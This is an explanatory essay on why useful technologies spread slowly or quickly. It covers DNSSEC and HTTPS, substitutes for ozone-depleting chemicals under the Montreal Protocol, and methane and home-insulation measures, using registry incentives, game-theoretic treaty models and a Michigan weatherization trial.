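The Dutch registry gave registrars a discount of €0.28 a year for each correctly signed .nl domain, and the Swedish registry used to give 10 kronor, about $1.10, for each .se domain. APNIC's *Why DNSSEC deployment remains so low* (2017) describes what Taejoong Chung and colleagues found at two registrars that received these discounts, KPN in the Netherlands and Loopia in Sweden. Both signed the records of all their domains, but KPN passed on the fingerprints only for .nl and Loopia only for .se. A resolver cannot use the signatures without the fingerprint. Both companies knew how to do this last step, but did it only for domains that earned a discount.

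This is good evidence because it compares each company's behaviour with and without the payment, though it covers only two companies. It also suggests the amounts at stake are tiny. If €0.28 per domain persuaded KPN, the last step cost it less than that, and it expected to earn even less from customers for taking it.

Chung and colleagues also bought domains from 20 popular registrars. Only three supported DNSSEC for customers who used the registrar's own servers, and nine offered no way to deploy it. Price seemed to matter a lot. The French company OVH offered DNSSEC free to customers who asked for it, and over 25% of its domains had it. GoDaddy charged $35 a year, and 0.02% of its domains had it. OVH's customers may be more technically minded, but that seems unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference.

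Many domain owners who wanted DNSSEC did not finish setting it up. Cloudflare hosted DNS records for domains bought elsewhere, so customers who turned on DNSSEC had to copy the fingerprint to their registrar themselves. About 40% of them never completed this step.

Automation removes it by letting the company hosting the domain publish the fingerprint in the domain's own zone, where the registry finds, checks and installs it. For later changes, the old key signs the new one, so an outsider can't insert a false key. Registries in Switzerland, Czechia, Sweden and several other countries already do this. In the example, automation that cut the cost from 5 to 3 would make signing worthwhile at today's 36% validation.

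The biggest gap is .com, which has 159.4 million domains, 42% of the world's total. Its registry can't automate fingerprint updates without approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, and that approval was still pending in August 2026. Since 2025, engineers have agreed on common guidelines, which APNIC describes. The guidelines recommend that registries reject any update that would break validation, and that resolvers keep new fingerprints for only 5 to 15 minutes at first so that owners can quickly undo a mistake.

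### Why HTTPS spread

HTTPS avoided the two-sided problem because all major browsers could check certificates long before most sites had one. A site that adopted HTTPS protected all its visitors, so it would have received the full 10 in the example.

For years, few websites used HTTPS. Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates in 2006, when .com alone had 40 million names. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and the encryption used a lot of computing power. Online shops adopted HTTPS partly because Visa and Mastercard required it, but this partial mandate did not lead most other sites to adopt it.

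Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, removed most of the cost when it began issuing free certificates in 2015. A program on the web server proves that the server's operator controls the domain, for instance by publishing a one-off code, then installs the certificate and renews it before it expires. Meanwhile, browser makers discouraged sites from keeping unencrypted pages. Google's campaign, which Emily Schechter (2017) presented in *Inside "MOAR TLS"*, dealt with the obstacles one at a time, and it took years before Chrome could label such pages "not secure". Free certificates, outreach and warnings overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

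Browser makers can't easily do the same for DNSSEC. The browser normally receives only an address from the resolver, with no indication of whether anyone validated it, so it has no basis for warning users about an unsigned domain.

### The case against DNSSEC

A mistake with DNSSEC can take a domain offline, and a registry's mistake can take a whole country's domains offline. On 5 May 2026 DENIC, the registry for .de, changed a signing key using new software. The software was supposed to create one key and copy it to three secure devices, but it created a different key on each. Only one of the three public keys went into the zone, so about two thirds of the signatures were invalid. DENIC's *Final Report* (2026) explains that the test environment had only one device, so tests couldn't reveal the error. Monitoring tools detected the bad signatures, but DENIC did not process the alerts correctly.

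For about three hours, people with validating resolvers had trouble reaching .de sites. Sites that had never adopted DNSSEC failed too, because resolvers could no longer verify the signed proof that these domains were unsigned. Users whose resolvers didn't validate noticed nothing. Cloudflare restored access by turning off validation for .de. Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley (2026) quote a colleague's view in *When DNSSEC goes wrong* that no user would have preferred an error to an unvalidated answer. Two months later the Albanian registry caused an outage by replacing its key while the root still held the old key's fingerprint. It ended the outage by removing DNSSEC from .al, which was still unsigned when Cloudflare (2026) described the incident.

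An owner has to count this risk as a cost. In the example, a 2% yearly chance of an outage that costs 100 adds an expected cost of 2 a year, which would cancel the saving from automation. False alarms also weaken the protection. If attackers forge one lookup in a million and mistakes break one in ten thousand, about 99% of validation failures come from mistakes, and operators learn to override them. *Optional Security Is Not An Option* (Trammell, 2018) gives neglect of base rates as one reason why optional security protocols have been hard to deploy.

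Critics also doubt that the attack is common enough to matter. Dave Taylor, replying to APNIC's 2024 article, argued that cybercriminals do equally well with or without DNSSEC. Ozment and Schechter had conceded in 2006 that attackers had easier targets. Censors routinely forge answers, but DNSSEC only exposes the forgery and doesn't get the user to the blocked site. There seems to be no good count of the attacks DNSSEC has prevented, so it is hard to weigh them against the outages.

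HTTPS already stops many of the remaining attacks, because an attacker who plants a false address for a bank's website can't present the bank's certificate. Ptacek and Ptacek conclude that DNSSEC adds nothing to a properly configured HTTPS site.

Lewis, who was on the original design team, thinks its members should treat low adoption as a criticism of the design instead of calling for more promotion. In the 1990s the designers didn't trust internet-connected computers to hold private keys, so operators had to sign every answer in advance, including answers about names that don't exist. This made DNSSEC complicated. The designers also expected domain owners to adopt first and the root to follow, possibly last. They therefore paid little attention to how a domain and the zone above it would exchange keys, which is the step where so many of Cloudflare's customers gave up.

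### The defenders' replies and the 2026 certificate rule

Some of these criticisms are now out of date. Ptacek and Ptacek complained in 2015 about outdated cryptography and recommended elliptic-curve signatures, which about 42% of the secured domains in Whisper Security's count now use. Barbara Jantzen, who works for a non-profit that promotes DNSSEC, replies to the critics in CircleID's *Common Beliefs About DNSSEC Put to the Test* (2026), which over 60 people in the industry endorsed. Jantzen fairly objects that a much-cited list of outages doesn't show how often signed domains fail. Not every key change causes problems, either. ICANN replaced the root's key on 11 October 2026, and its *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) reports no sign of widespread disruption.

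Neuteboom and colleagues compare the .de outage with damage to a badly protected undersea cable, which nobody takes as proof that cables are useless. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the internet clearly needs cables and the dispute is about whether it needs DNSSEC.

A better reply to the claim that HTTPS makes DNSSEC unnecessary is that HTTPS itself depends on the DNS. Before issuing a certificate, a certificate authority usually looks up the domain to check that the applicant controls it. An attacker who forges the answer to that lookup may get a genuine certificate for somebody else's site, which browsers will accept without a warning. DNSSEC can prevent this, but only if the certificate authority checks the DNSSEC signatures. *Restating the case for DNSSEC* (2026) also disputes the claim and points to DNSSEC's role in establishing trust.

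Since 15 March 2026, certificate authorities have had to validate DNSSEC wherever a domain uses it. The rule comes from CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025), a vote by certificate issuers and browser makers. Nobody voted against it. According to the proposal, the rule should add little work for certificate authorities, since large ones already validated and few domains were signed. Domain owners can publish records that limit who may issue certificates for their domain, and DNSSEC stops an attacker from altering or hiding those records. According to Feisty Duck's *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory* (2026), the forum voted again in May 2026, this time on more precise limits on who may issue certificates.

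The rule doesn't require anyone to sign, but a domain owner who does no longer has to wait for users' resolvers to get protection against false certificates, because every certificate authority has to validate. If this protection accounts for 4 of the 10 that full protection is worth, signing is worth 4 + 0.36 × 6 = 6.16, which exceeds the cost of 5. If it accounts for only 2, signing is worth 2 + 0.36 × 8 = 4.88, and the owner still doesn't sign.

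## Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals

The ozone layer lies mostly 15 to 30 kilometres above the ground and absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, damage this layer. For decades manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards, because they are cheap, stable, non-flammable and hardly toxic. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that every country has since joined, the world has phased out 99.5% of its ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty.

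Neither Rust nor DNSSEC has been adopted nearly as widely as the substitutes for CFCs. A common explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success is that these substitutes were ready before the negotiations, so complying took little effort. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) quotes a 2002 *New York Times* article that gave this explanation, and tests it. The explanation is true of spray cans but much less true of refrigerators and air conditioners.

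### From the 1974 warning to a ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, which are too stable to break down near the ground, drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The second step releases the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy a large number of ozone molecules.

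Spray cans were the first products to move away from CFCs. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large consumer products company, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and competitors followed. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Switching cost very little, since companies could sell pump sprays and roll-on deodorants instead. But the ban did nothing to replace CFCs in refrigerants, foams and solvents, where substitution was harder. Dugoua finds no rise in research on substitutes for these uses after the ban.

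The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed restricting the other uses in 1980, but industry lobbied against the proposal. The case for acting soon also looked weaker after the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of future ozone loss from 16% to between 2 and 4%, and the new Reagan administration disliked regulation. Around 1981 the manufacturers gave up their research on substitutes.

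In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No models had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed at first about whether CFCs were the cause. Governments agreed anyway, in Montreal in September 1987, to halve the production and consumption of CFCs by 1998. The evidence against CFCs became much stronger over the following six months. The treaty's members agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline for richer countries to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

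### What was ready in 1987

Chemists had known for decades which kinds of compounds might serve as substitutes. A molecule of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does much less damage to the ozone layer because most of it breaks down before reaching the stratosphere. Replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine and so does not deplete the ozone layer. Patents on such compounds go back to the 1930s, and factories were already making HCFC-22 in large quantities.

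For most candidate molecules, companies still had to find out whether the chemical was toxic, how to make it cheaply by the tonne, and how to adapt existing equipment to it. By the late 1970s DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had identified several replacements, but all were too toxic or too expensive (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Manufacturers around 1981 expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and Maxwell and Briscoe give a later projection of five to ten times. At those prices, customers had little reason to buy substitutes while CFCs were still on sale.

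Companies could easily make some of the CFC cut agreed in 1987 by recycling CFCs, leaking less, and switching the remaining spray cans, most of them in Europe, to other propellants. Only the last part of the cut, in refrigeration and air conditioning, needed new chemicals.

### Did the treaty bring forth new inventions?

If the substitutes had been ready, the treaty would have had little effect on research. Dugoua took 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts of the time considered the best candidates, and counted the US patents and scientific articles that mentioned them each year. Patenting might have grown in the 1990s for reasons unrelated to ozone, so Dugoua compared these molecules with 28 others from a US list of hazardous air pollutants. The pollutants have similar industrial uses but no connection with the ozone layer, and their counts had followed a similar trend before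 1987. The estimated effect is

(change for the substitutes) − (change for the comparison chemicals).

Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, its annual count rose by about 21 patents more than the comparison chemicals' did, an increase of almost 400% over the pre-treaty average. The number of articles rose by more than 500%, from about two a year.

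These percentages are probably too high, because about 40% of the patents mention more than one of the molecules and this method counts those patents several times. Dugoua also treated the 14 molecules as a single unit and compared it with a mix of pollutants, weighted to match the substitutes' history up to 1985. By that method, patents rose by about 135% and articles by about 180%. These lower figures seem safer to quote, and they still mean that research more than doubled.

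Dugoua's monthly counts show that patents on substitutes climbed gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had already made their inventions and kept them secret until a treaty made them valuable, patents would have spiked in the autumn of 1987 as companies rushed to file before their competitors. Of the 566 companies that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers account for 43% of the patents. DuPont and its American rival Allied probably had a head start on a few technologies, since they filed some patents within weeks of the treaty that other inventors later cited heavily, but most of their patents came after 1989.

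The treaty's own effect on the increase is harder to show. The comparison accounts for anything that affected industrial chemicals in general, but not for other events that affected only CFCs. The most important of these was the scientific evidence, which by March 1988 tied the ozone hole to CFCs. Dugoua considers whether worried consumers drove the research, and finds that patents also rose sharply for almost all of the six molecules that had no consumer uses. But better evidence also made strict regulation more likely, with or without this treaty. DuPont had revived its research in 1986, a year before the treaty was signed. Companies seem to have responded to the prospect of binding limits, for which the treaty then set a schedule.

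### Why DuPont changed sides

In September 1986 DuPont, which had fought CFC regulation for more than a decade, came out in favour of an international limit. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had a commercial reason. The American aerosol ban had left producers with too many factories, and the price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, had not risen in over ten years. The substitutes were much harder to make, and only a few large companies could afford the research and the plants, so those companies could expect less competition and higher margins. But customers had no reason to pay more for substitutes unless governments restricted CFCs.

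DuPont also wanted the restrictions to be international. Because of the aerosol ban, American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market, while European companies went on selling CFCs for sprays. A treaty would bind the Europeans too, and it was likely to be milder than the rules the EPA might impose.

Customers had less reason to resist the substitutes than their higher price suggests. Suppose a $600 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs. If the substitute costs ten times as much, the refrigerator's price rises by $18, or 3%. The gains from a ban went to a handful of chemical companies, while the costs were spread over millions of buyers who would hardly notice them. For DuPont, regulation raised the private benefit in the adoption condition as well as adding a penalty.

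In March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. An executive testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that nobody needed to, because DuPont had made the commercial choice in 1986. From then on the science and the company's interest favored the same course, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so it could afford to stop making them for either reason.

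The plan did not go entirely as DuPont had hoped. Congress taxed the extra profits on the remaining CFCs and set an end date for HCFCs. Electronics companies, which DuPont had expected to wait for a new solvent, learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to make boards that needed no cleaning. Worldwide use of the companies' main CFC solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

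Falkner thinks accounts of the treaty give governments too much credit. Governments never seriously considered running their own research on substitutes, so they depended on companies to tell them what was feasible. Once DuPont and the German producer Hoechst had both committed to a complete phase-out in 1988, politicians could propose one without seeming reckless. Falkner calls this influence "technological power". It means the timetable partly followed the companies' plans. This is consistent with Dugoua's results, since the companies were announcing what they could do under a treaty that already restricted them.

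Refrigeration manufacturers relied on the chemical companies for replacements, and their use of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. Hydrocarbons such as butane cool well and don't harm the ozone layer, but manufacturers had already rejected them because they are flammable. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company to build ten hydrocarbon refrigerators, and by 1996 the technology had 90% of the German household market. In the United States, safety rules kept it out, and manufacturers who had already chosen HFCs did not want to switch again. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the Montreal Protocol's members had to agree on the Kigali Amendment to cut them too.

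### How a modest treaty led to a strict one

In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett formalized the idea of an easy treaty with a model in which each country would rather free ride on the others' pollution cuts. In the model, a large group of countries will stick to an agreement only if the cuts are cheap, in which case most of them would have made the cuts anyway. On this view, the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it changed little. A 1987 EPA study seems to support this, since it estimated that the benefits to the United States, mainly cancers avoided, far exceeded the costs to industry.

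Dugoua accepts that the 1987 targets were modest, but points out that the cost of cutting pollution is fixed in the model. Suppose eliminating the first half of CFC use costs 4, eliminating the second half costs 15, and each is worth 10. Governments will agree to the first half and refuse the second. If the first agreement leads companies to develop substitutes that bring the cost of the second half down to 7, governments will agree to the second half too. Something like this happened between 1987 and 1992. In 1988 the industry didn't expect to produce HFC-134a, the leading replacement in refrigerators and car air conditioners, on a commercial scale before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would begin by the end of 1990.

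Barrett's account therefore fits the treaty of 1987 better than the bans of 1990 and 1992. The first target didn't need to be ambitious to start research on substitutes, but companies had to believe it would stay in force. The United States had also restricted CFCs in 1978, for a use that didn't require new chemicals, and research on substitutes stopped three years later.

### Trade restrictions

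Companies had reason to believe in the limits partly because the treaty punished countries that stayed out. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members or import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. The treaty also threatened a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics.

In a simple model, ten identical countries each decide whether to join the treaty. Joining costs a country 4, and the cut it makes brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all ten join, each gets 10 − 4 = 6. But a country gains only 1 from its own cut, so joining leaves it 3 worse off whatever the others do. Without a penalty, no country joins. Greenhouse gases pose the same free-riding problem.

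Now suppose that members and non-members stop trading, and that each country loses 1 for every country on the other side. If *k* of the other nine are members, a country that joins loses trade with the remaining 9 − *k*, so joining yields

1 − 4 − (9 − *k*) = *k* − 12.

A country that stays out loses trade with the *k* members and gets −*k*. If it joins, it gets *k* − 12. Both figures leave out the benefit from other countries' cuts, which it receives either way. Joining is better when *k* − 12 > −*k*, or when *k* is more than 6.

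| Other countries inside | Joining | Staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 3 | −9 | −3 |
| 6 | −6 | −6 |
| 7 | −5 | −7 |
| 9 | −3 | −9 |

The trade restrictions have turned free riding into a tipping problem like the one that holds back DNSSEC. Once seven countries have joined, the other three want to join too. But the first country to join is worse off than it would have been without the restrictions, because it loses its trade with all the others.

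The treaty dealt with this by binding nobody until at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. A country could therefore ratify early without losing anything. Suppose the ten countries set the threshold at eight. The eighth country to ratify brings the treaty into force. It gains 8 from the eight cuts, pays 4 and loses 2 in trade with the two outsiders, which leaves it with 8 − 4 − 2 = 2. If it refuses, there is no treaty and it gets 0, so it ratifies. The last two countries then join to recover their trade. The real threshold was easier to organise than eleven suggests, because a few rich economies used most of the world's CFCs. The treaty took effect on schedule, on 1 January 1989.

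Countries differ, and some would have stayed out even then. Suppose the cost for one poorer country is 11. With all nine others inside, joining yields 1 − 11 = −10 and staying out yields −9. A payment of 2 would make joining the better choice. The nine others would gain far more than they paid, since each would get 1 from the restored trade and 1 from the poorer country's cut, for a total of 18.

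Developing countries made a version of this argument in London in 1990. Industrialised countries had used more than 80% of CFCs, but consumption was growing fast elsewhere, and the treaty could fail if large developing countries refused to join. The treaty's members set up a fund to help pay for developing countries' transition. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. That timing suggests the money mattered, although trade restrictions were also beginning to take effect, so the two influences are hard to separate. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million is left over from earlier years.

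Barrett later argued that the trade measures had solved the treaty's enforcement problem. It helped that customs officers can inspect a refrigerator for CFCs, an advantage that would be hard to reproduce for some other technologies, including AI models.

### Methyl bromide and CFC-11

The treaty worked less smoothly for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill worms, fungi and weeds before planting strawberries and tomatoes. Richer countries agreed to stop using it by 2005, but could ask for exemptions where growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. For 2005 the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, and some Californian strawberry growers used the gas until 2016. The treaty also exempts, without limit, the fumigation of goods to stop pests from crossing borders, which has used about 10,000 tonnes a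 year.

Methyl bromide was harder to replace than CFCs, partly because no single substitute kills everything it kills. Incentives were also worse. The cost fell on a small, well-organised group of growers, who competed with growers in Mexico that had ten more years to comply. No company of DuPont's size stood to profit from the ban. And because an exemption depended on showing that the alternatives were too expensive, growers had little reason to make them cheaper. Still, the exemptions shrank almost every year as growers slowly adopted the alternatives.

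Some makers of insulating foam cheated by using the gas CFC-11 illegally. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Countries were reporting almost no production, yet annual emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes. The next year Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with models of where the wind had come from, and traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Foam makers there had told investigators from a campaign group that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back to their earlier level.

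The ban had evidently not removed the incentive to use CFCs, even twenty years after substitutes came into ordinary use. Scientists found the cheating because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and they can measure it from another country, without the producer's permission. Even so, finding it took about five years, and they could not trace the rest of the increase because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed new stations but could not agree on how to run them. They also discussed HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making HCFC-22. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23 don't match what countries report, and nobody has fully explained the gap.

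### Is the ozone layer recovering?

CFCs last so long in the atmosphere that the ozone layer responds slowly even to a complete ban. Levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, and its executive summary is already out, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

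The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend, because it also depends on the weather. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring and covered an average of 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually powerful ring of winds around Antarctica, which kept the air inside cold enough for chlorine to destroy ozone. If the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000, the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

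A gap in the treaty could delay the ozone layer's recovery. The limits don't apply to ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that the use instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that at current rates these leaks would set back recovery over the middle latitudes, where most people live, by about seven years.

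## Cutting carbon and methane emissions

A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, but almost every business and household causes greenhouse gas emissions. The two most important of these gases are carbon dioxide, which comes mainly from burning coal, oil and gas, and methane, which escapes from farms, landfills, coal mines, wells and pipelines. Ways of cutting both have been on sale for years but have spread slowly, which raises two separate puzzles. Some measures should save their adopters money, yet people still need persuading to adopt them. Others cost their adopters more than they return, and nearly all of the benefit goes to other people.

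### The abatement cost curve

An abatement cost curve is a chart of what it would cost to cut emissions. Each measure appears as a block. The block's width is the amount of emissions the measure would avoid, and its height is the net cost per tonne:

(cost of the measure − money it saves) / tonnes avoided.

Suppose new lighting costs an office £1,000, saves £1,600 in electricity over its lifetime and avoids 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Its net cost is −£600, or −£60 a tonne, so it is a negative-cost measure and its block on the marginal abatement cost curve sits below the axis. If a heat pump costs £6,000 more than a boiler, saves £3,000 and avoids 30 tonnes, its block rises to £100 a tonne. The blocks run from the cheapest on the left to the most expensive on the right, so a reader can see how many tonnes can be avoided below any given price.

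The consulting firm McKinsey drew attention to the negative-cost part of the curve in 2007. According to Resources, it analysed more than 250 ways to cut emissions and predicted that many would save money over time, especially better lighting, heating systems and appliances.

The curve ranks negative-cost measures poorly. Taylor (2012), in *The ranking of negative-cost emissions reduction measures*, considers a choice between insulating two houses that are identical except that one has gas heating and the other electric. Suppose insulation would leave either owner £1,000 better off, and would avoid 10 tonnes of emissions in the gas-heated house and 20 in the other. The net costs are −£100 and −£50 a tonne, so the curve puts the gas-heated house first, even though insulating the other would avoid twice the emissions for the same financial gain. Taylor proves that any single score for ranking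 negative-cost measures has problems of this sort. The ranking matters less here, though, than whether the savings exist.

### Methane worth capturing

Methane is the main component of natural gas, so a company that stops a leak can sell the gas it saves. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that coal, oil and gas operations released 124 million tonnes of methane in 2025. Existing technology could prevent about 70% of this, or nearly 85 million tonnes. More than 35 million tonnes of that could be avoided at no net cost, because the captured gas would be worth more than the equipment and labour. The cheapest measures include checking regularly for leaks, catching the vapour that escapes from storage tanks, and replacing gas-driven pumps with electric ones.

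The amount of methane that companies can capture at no net cost depends on the price of gas. A tonne of methane contains about 52 million British thermal units (MMBtu), a common unit for pricing gas. At $4 per MMBtu the tonne sells for $208, and at $8 it sells for $416. Equipment that costs $300 per tonne captured loses $92 at the lower price and earns $116 at the higher one. The IEA based its 35 million tonnes on average prices in 2025. In 2026 conflict in the Middle East nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut off close to 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas supply. Prices rose, and the IEA's *Tackling methane emissions would strengthen energy security amid crisis* (2026) notes that the no-cost amount rose with them. A company that buys the equipment during a price spike must recover its money over the following years, when gas may be cheap again, so it has some reason to wait.

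Companies also pass up savings because of how they are organised. Gerarden and colleagues describe Green Lights, a voluntary programme that gave firms technical help with efficient lighting. The firms made money-saving upgrades that they had not made on their own. Researchers traced the earlier inaction to managers who rationed capital and to split incentives between divisions.

Both problems could easily arise with methane. Suppose an oil company can borrow at 8%, new wells return 25% and leak repairs return 12%. Both investments are profitable, so in theory the company should borrow enough for both. But if head office gives the field manager a fixed budget, and there are enough wells to use it up, the leaks go unrepaired. A pipeline company may have even less reason to repair leaks, since the gas it carries often belongs to someone else.

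The leaks are also hard to find. In one study that the IEA cites, researchers detected no emissions at 55 to 60% of the oil and gas sites they visited, while the top 10% of sources produced about 90% of the methane. Stopping a large leak may pay for itself many times over, but a company first has to inspect many sites with nothing to fix.

### Norway's rules and everyone else's pledges

In 1971, Norway banned flaring (burning off unwanted gas) except in emergencies. The IEA dates Norway's tax on flaring and venting to 2015. The country's oil and gas industry now has the lowest methane emissions in the world per unit of energy produced. If every country matched that rate, methane emissions from oil and gas would fall by more than 90%, according to the IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026).

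That figure probably overstates what Norway's rules would achieve elsewhere. The IEA estimates that existing technology could avoid only about three quarters of the world's oil and gas methane, so part of Norway's lead must have other causes. Norway produces its oil and gas offshore, from a fairly small number of large fields. In the United States, about 80% of active wells produce less than 15 barrels a day, so inspecting them costs far more per barrel. Even so, the IEA calculates that oil and gas methane would fall by more than half if every country limited flaring and venting, required leak checks and set equipment standards. Governments can impose such rules without first measuring how much each site emits.

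Most governments have preferred pledges. The Global Methane Pledge, launched in 2021 and joined by 159 countries and the European Union, aims to cut the world's methane emissions by 30% by 2030. Company commitments to near-zero emissions cover more than half of oil and gas production, up from less than 20% in 2021. But the IEA sees no sign that methane emissions from fossil fuels are falling. Emissions per unit of oil and gas have dropped by around 10% since 2019, but growth in production has cancelled the gain.

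### Are the savings real?

The 35 million tonnes might not all be as cheap to avoid as the IEA estimates. The figure comes from a model of equipment costs, leak rates and gas prices, and even the leak rates are uncertain. Two 2025 studies, for example, put methane emissions from Chinese coal mines at about 14 million and 21 million tonnes a year.

Researchers have checked predicted savings against actual bills much more extensively for home energy efficiency. Gerarden and colleagues review the evidence for their three explanations of the energy-efficiency gap, which is people's failure to make energy-saving purchases that seem profitable.

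Market failures are the first reason that known ways to save energy go unadopted. Split incentives between landlords and tenants, or between builders and buyers, may affect 35% of the energy used in American homes. In California, owner-occupied homes are 13% more likely than rented ones to have insulated walls and 20% more likely to have insulated ceilings. But the resulting waste is only a few percent of the energy that rented homes use.

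People may also make poor decisions about their own money. Almost half the car buyers in one survey said they had not considered fuel costs. Finally, the predicted savings may be wrong. A review of 42 utility conservation programmes found that improvements to existing homes saved between 15% and 117% of what engineers had predicted. When Mexico subsidised new appliances, refrigerators saved only a quarter of the electricity the World Bank had forecast, and new air conditioners increased consumption.

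The right policy depends on which explanation is correct. A government can require landlords to insulate or put fuel costs on a label in the showroom, but if the savings aren't real, these policies push people into bad purchases. Trucking companies pay for their own fuel and so have good reason to save it, yet they have been slow to adopt fuel-saving equipment that American regulators consider profitable. Resources reports that the economists Winston Harrington and Alan Krupnick found little evidence of market failure or inattention in trucking. The equipment may have drawbacks that the regulators missed, such as lower reliability.

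### The Michigan insulation trial

*Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) tested predicted energy savings in the Weatherization Assistance Program, which gives low-income American households free insulation, draught-proofing and furnaces. The work cost about $5,000 per home. Auditors run an engineering model for each house, and the programme pays only for measures that the model predicts will save at least as much as they cost.

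Because the researchers could not bar anyone from a federal programme, they randomly chose about a quarter of some 30,000 eligible households in Michigan and encouraged them to apply. Their staff made almost 7,000 home visits and over 32,000 phone calls, helped with the paperwork and sometimes drove people to the programme's offices. Take-up rose from less than 1% to about 6%, and the effort cost more than $1,000 for each home improved.

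The researchers estimated the effect of the work itself essentially by dividing the difference in energy use between the two groups by the difference in take-up. For example, if average energy use is 1% lower in the encouraged group, and 5 percentage points more of its households had the work done, those additional households must have cut their use by 0.01/0.05 = 20%. The researchers' actual estimate was also about 20%.

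The homes saved 17 MMBtu a year, far less than the 56 the model had predicted. The savings were worth about $233 a year, or roughly $3,700 over the 16 years that the improvements last on average. That is less than the $4,585 the improvements cost, even without counting interest. If the households had paid for the work themselves, their return would have been −2.3% a year. For society it was −7.8%, even after counting the benefits of less pollution. The researchers also measured indoor temperatures in a sample of homes and found no significant evidence that people had used the savings to keep their houses warmer.

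Fowlie and colleagues suggest that people may fail to buy insulation because it is a poor investment. That could explain why households don't pay for it, but not why so few accepted it free, when it was worth $233 a year to them. The application process was long and demanding, and some households may have doubted that anything would come of it. The trial therefore offers evidence that both exaggerated savings and hassle are obstacles to adoption.

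### The advocates' reply

The results first appeared in a 2015 draft, which efficiency advocates immediately attacked. ACEEE objected in *Residential energy efficiency works* (2015) that nobody expects a programme for poor households to pay for itself through energy savings alone, since crews also fix dangerous wiring and gas leaks and install smoke detectors. The trial covered one programme in one state, at a time when the 2009 economic stimulus had given it a large amount of money that inexperienced staff had to spend quickly.

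The US Energy Department, which runs the programme, made more specific objections in *Getting It Right* (2015). The Michigan homes had average energy bills of $1,175 a year, compared with $1,863 for single-family homes in the programme nationally, so a 20% saving would be worth about 60% more in a typical home than in the Michigan ones. The trial's costs also included health and safety work, which the Department put at about 15% of the total.

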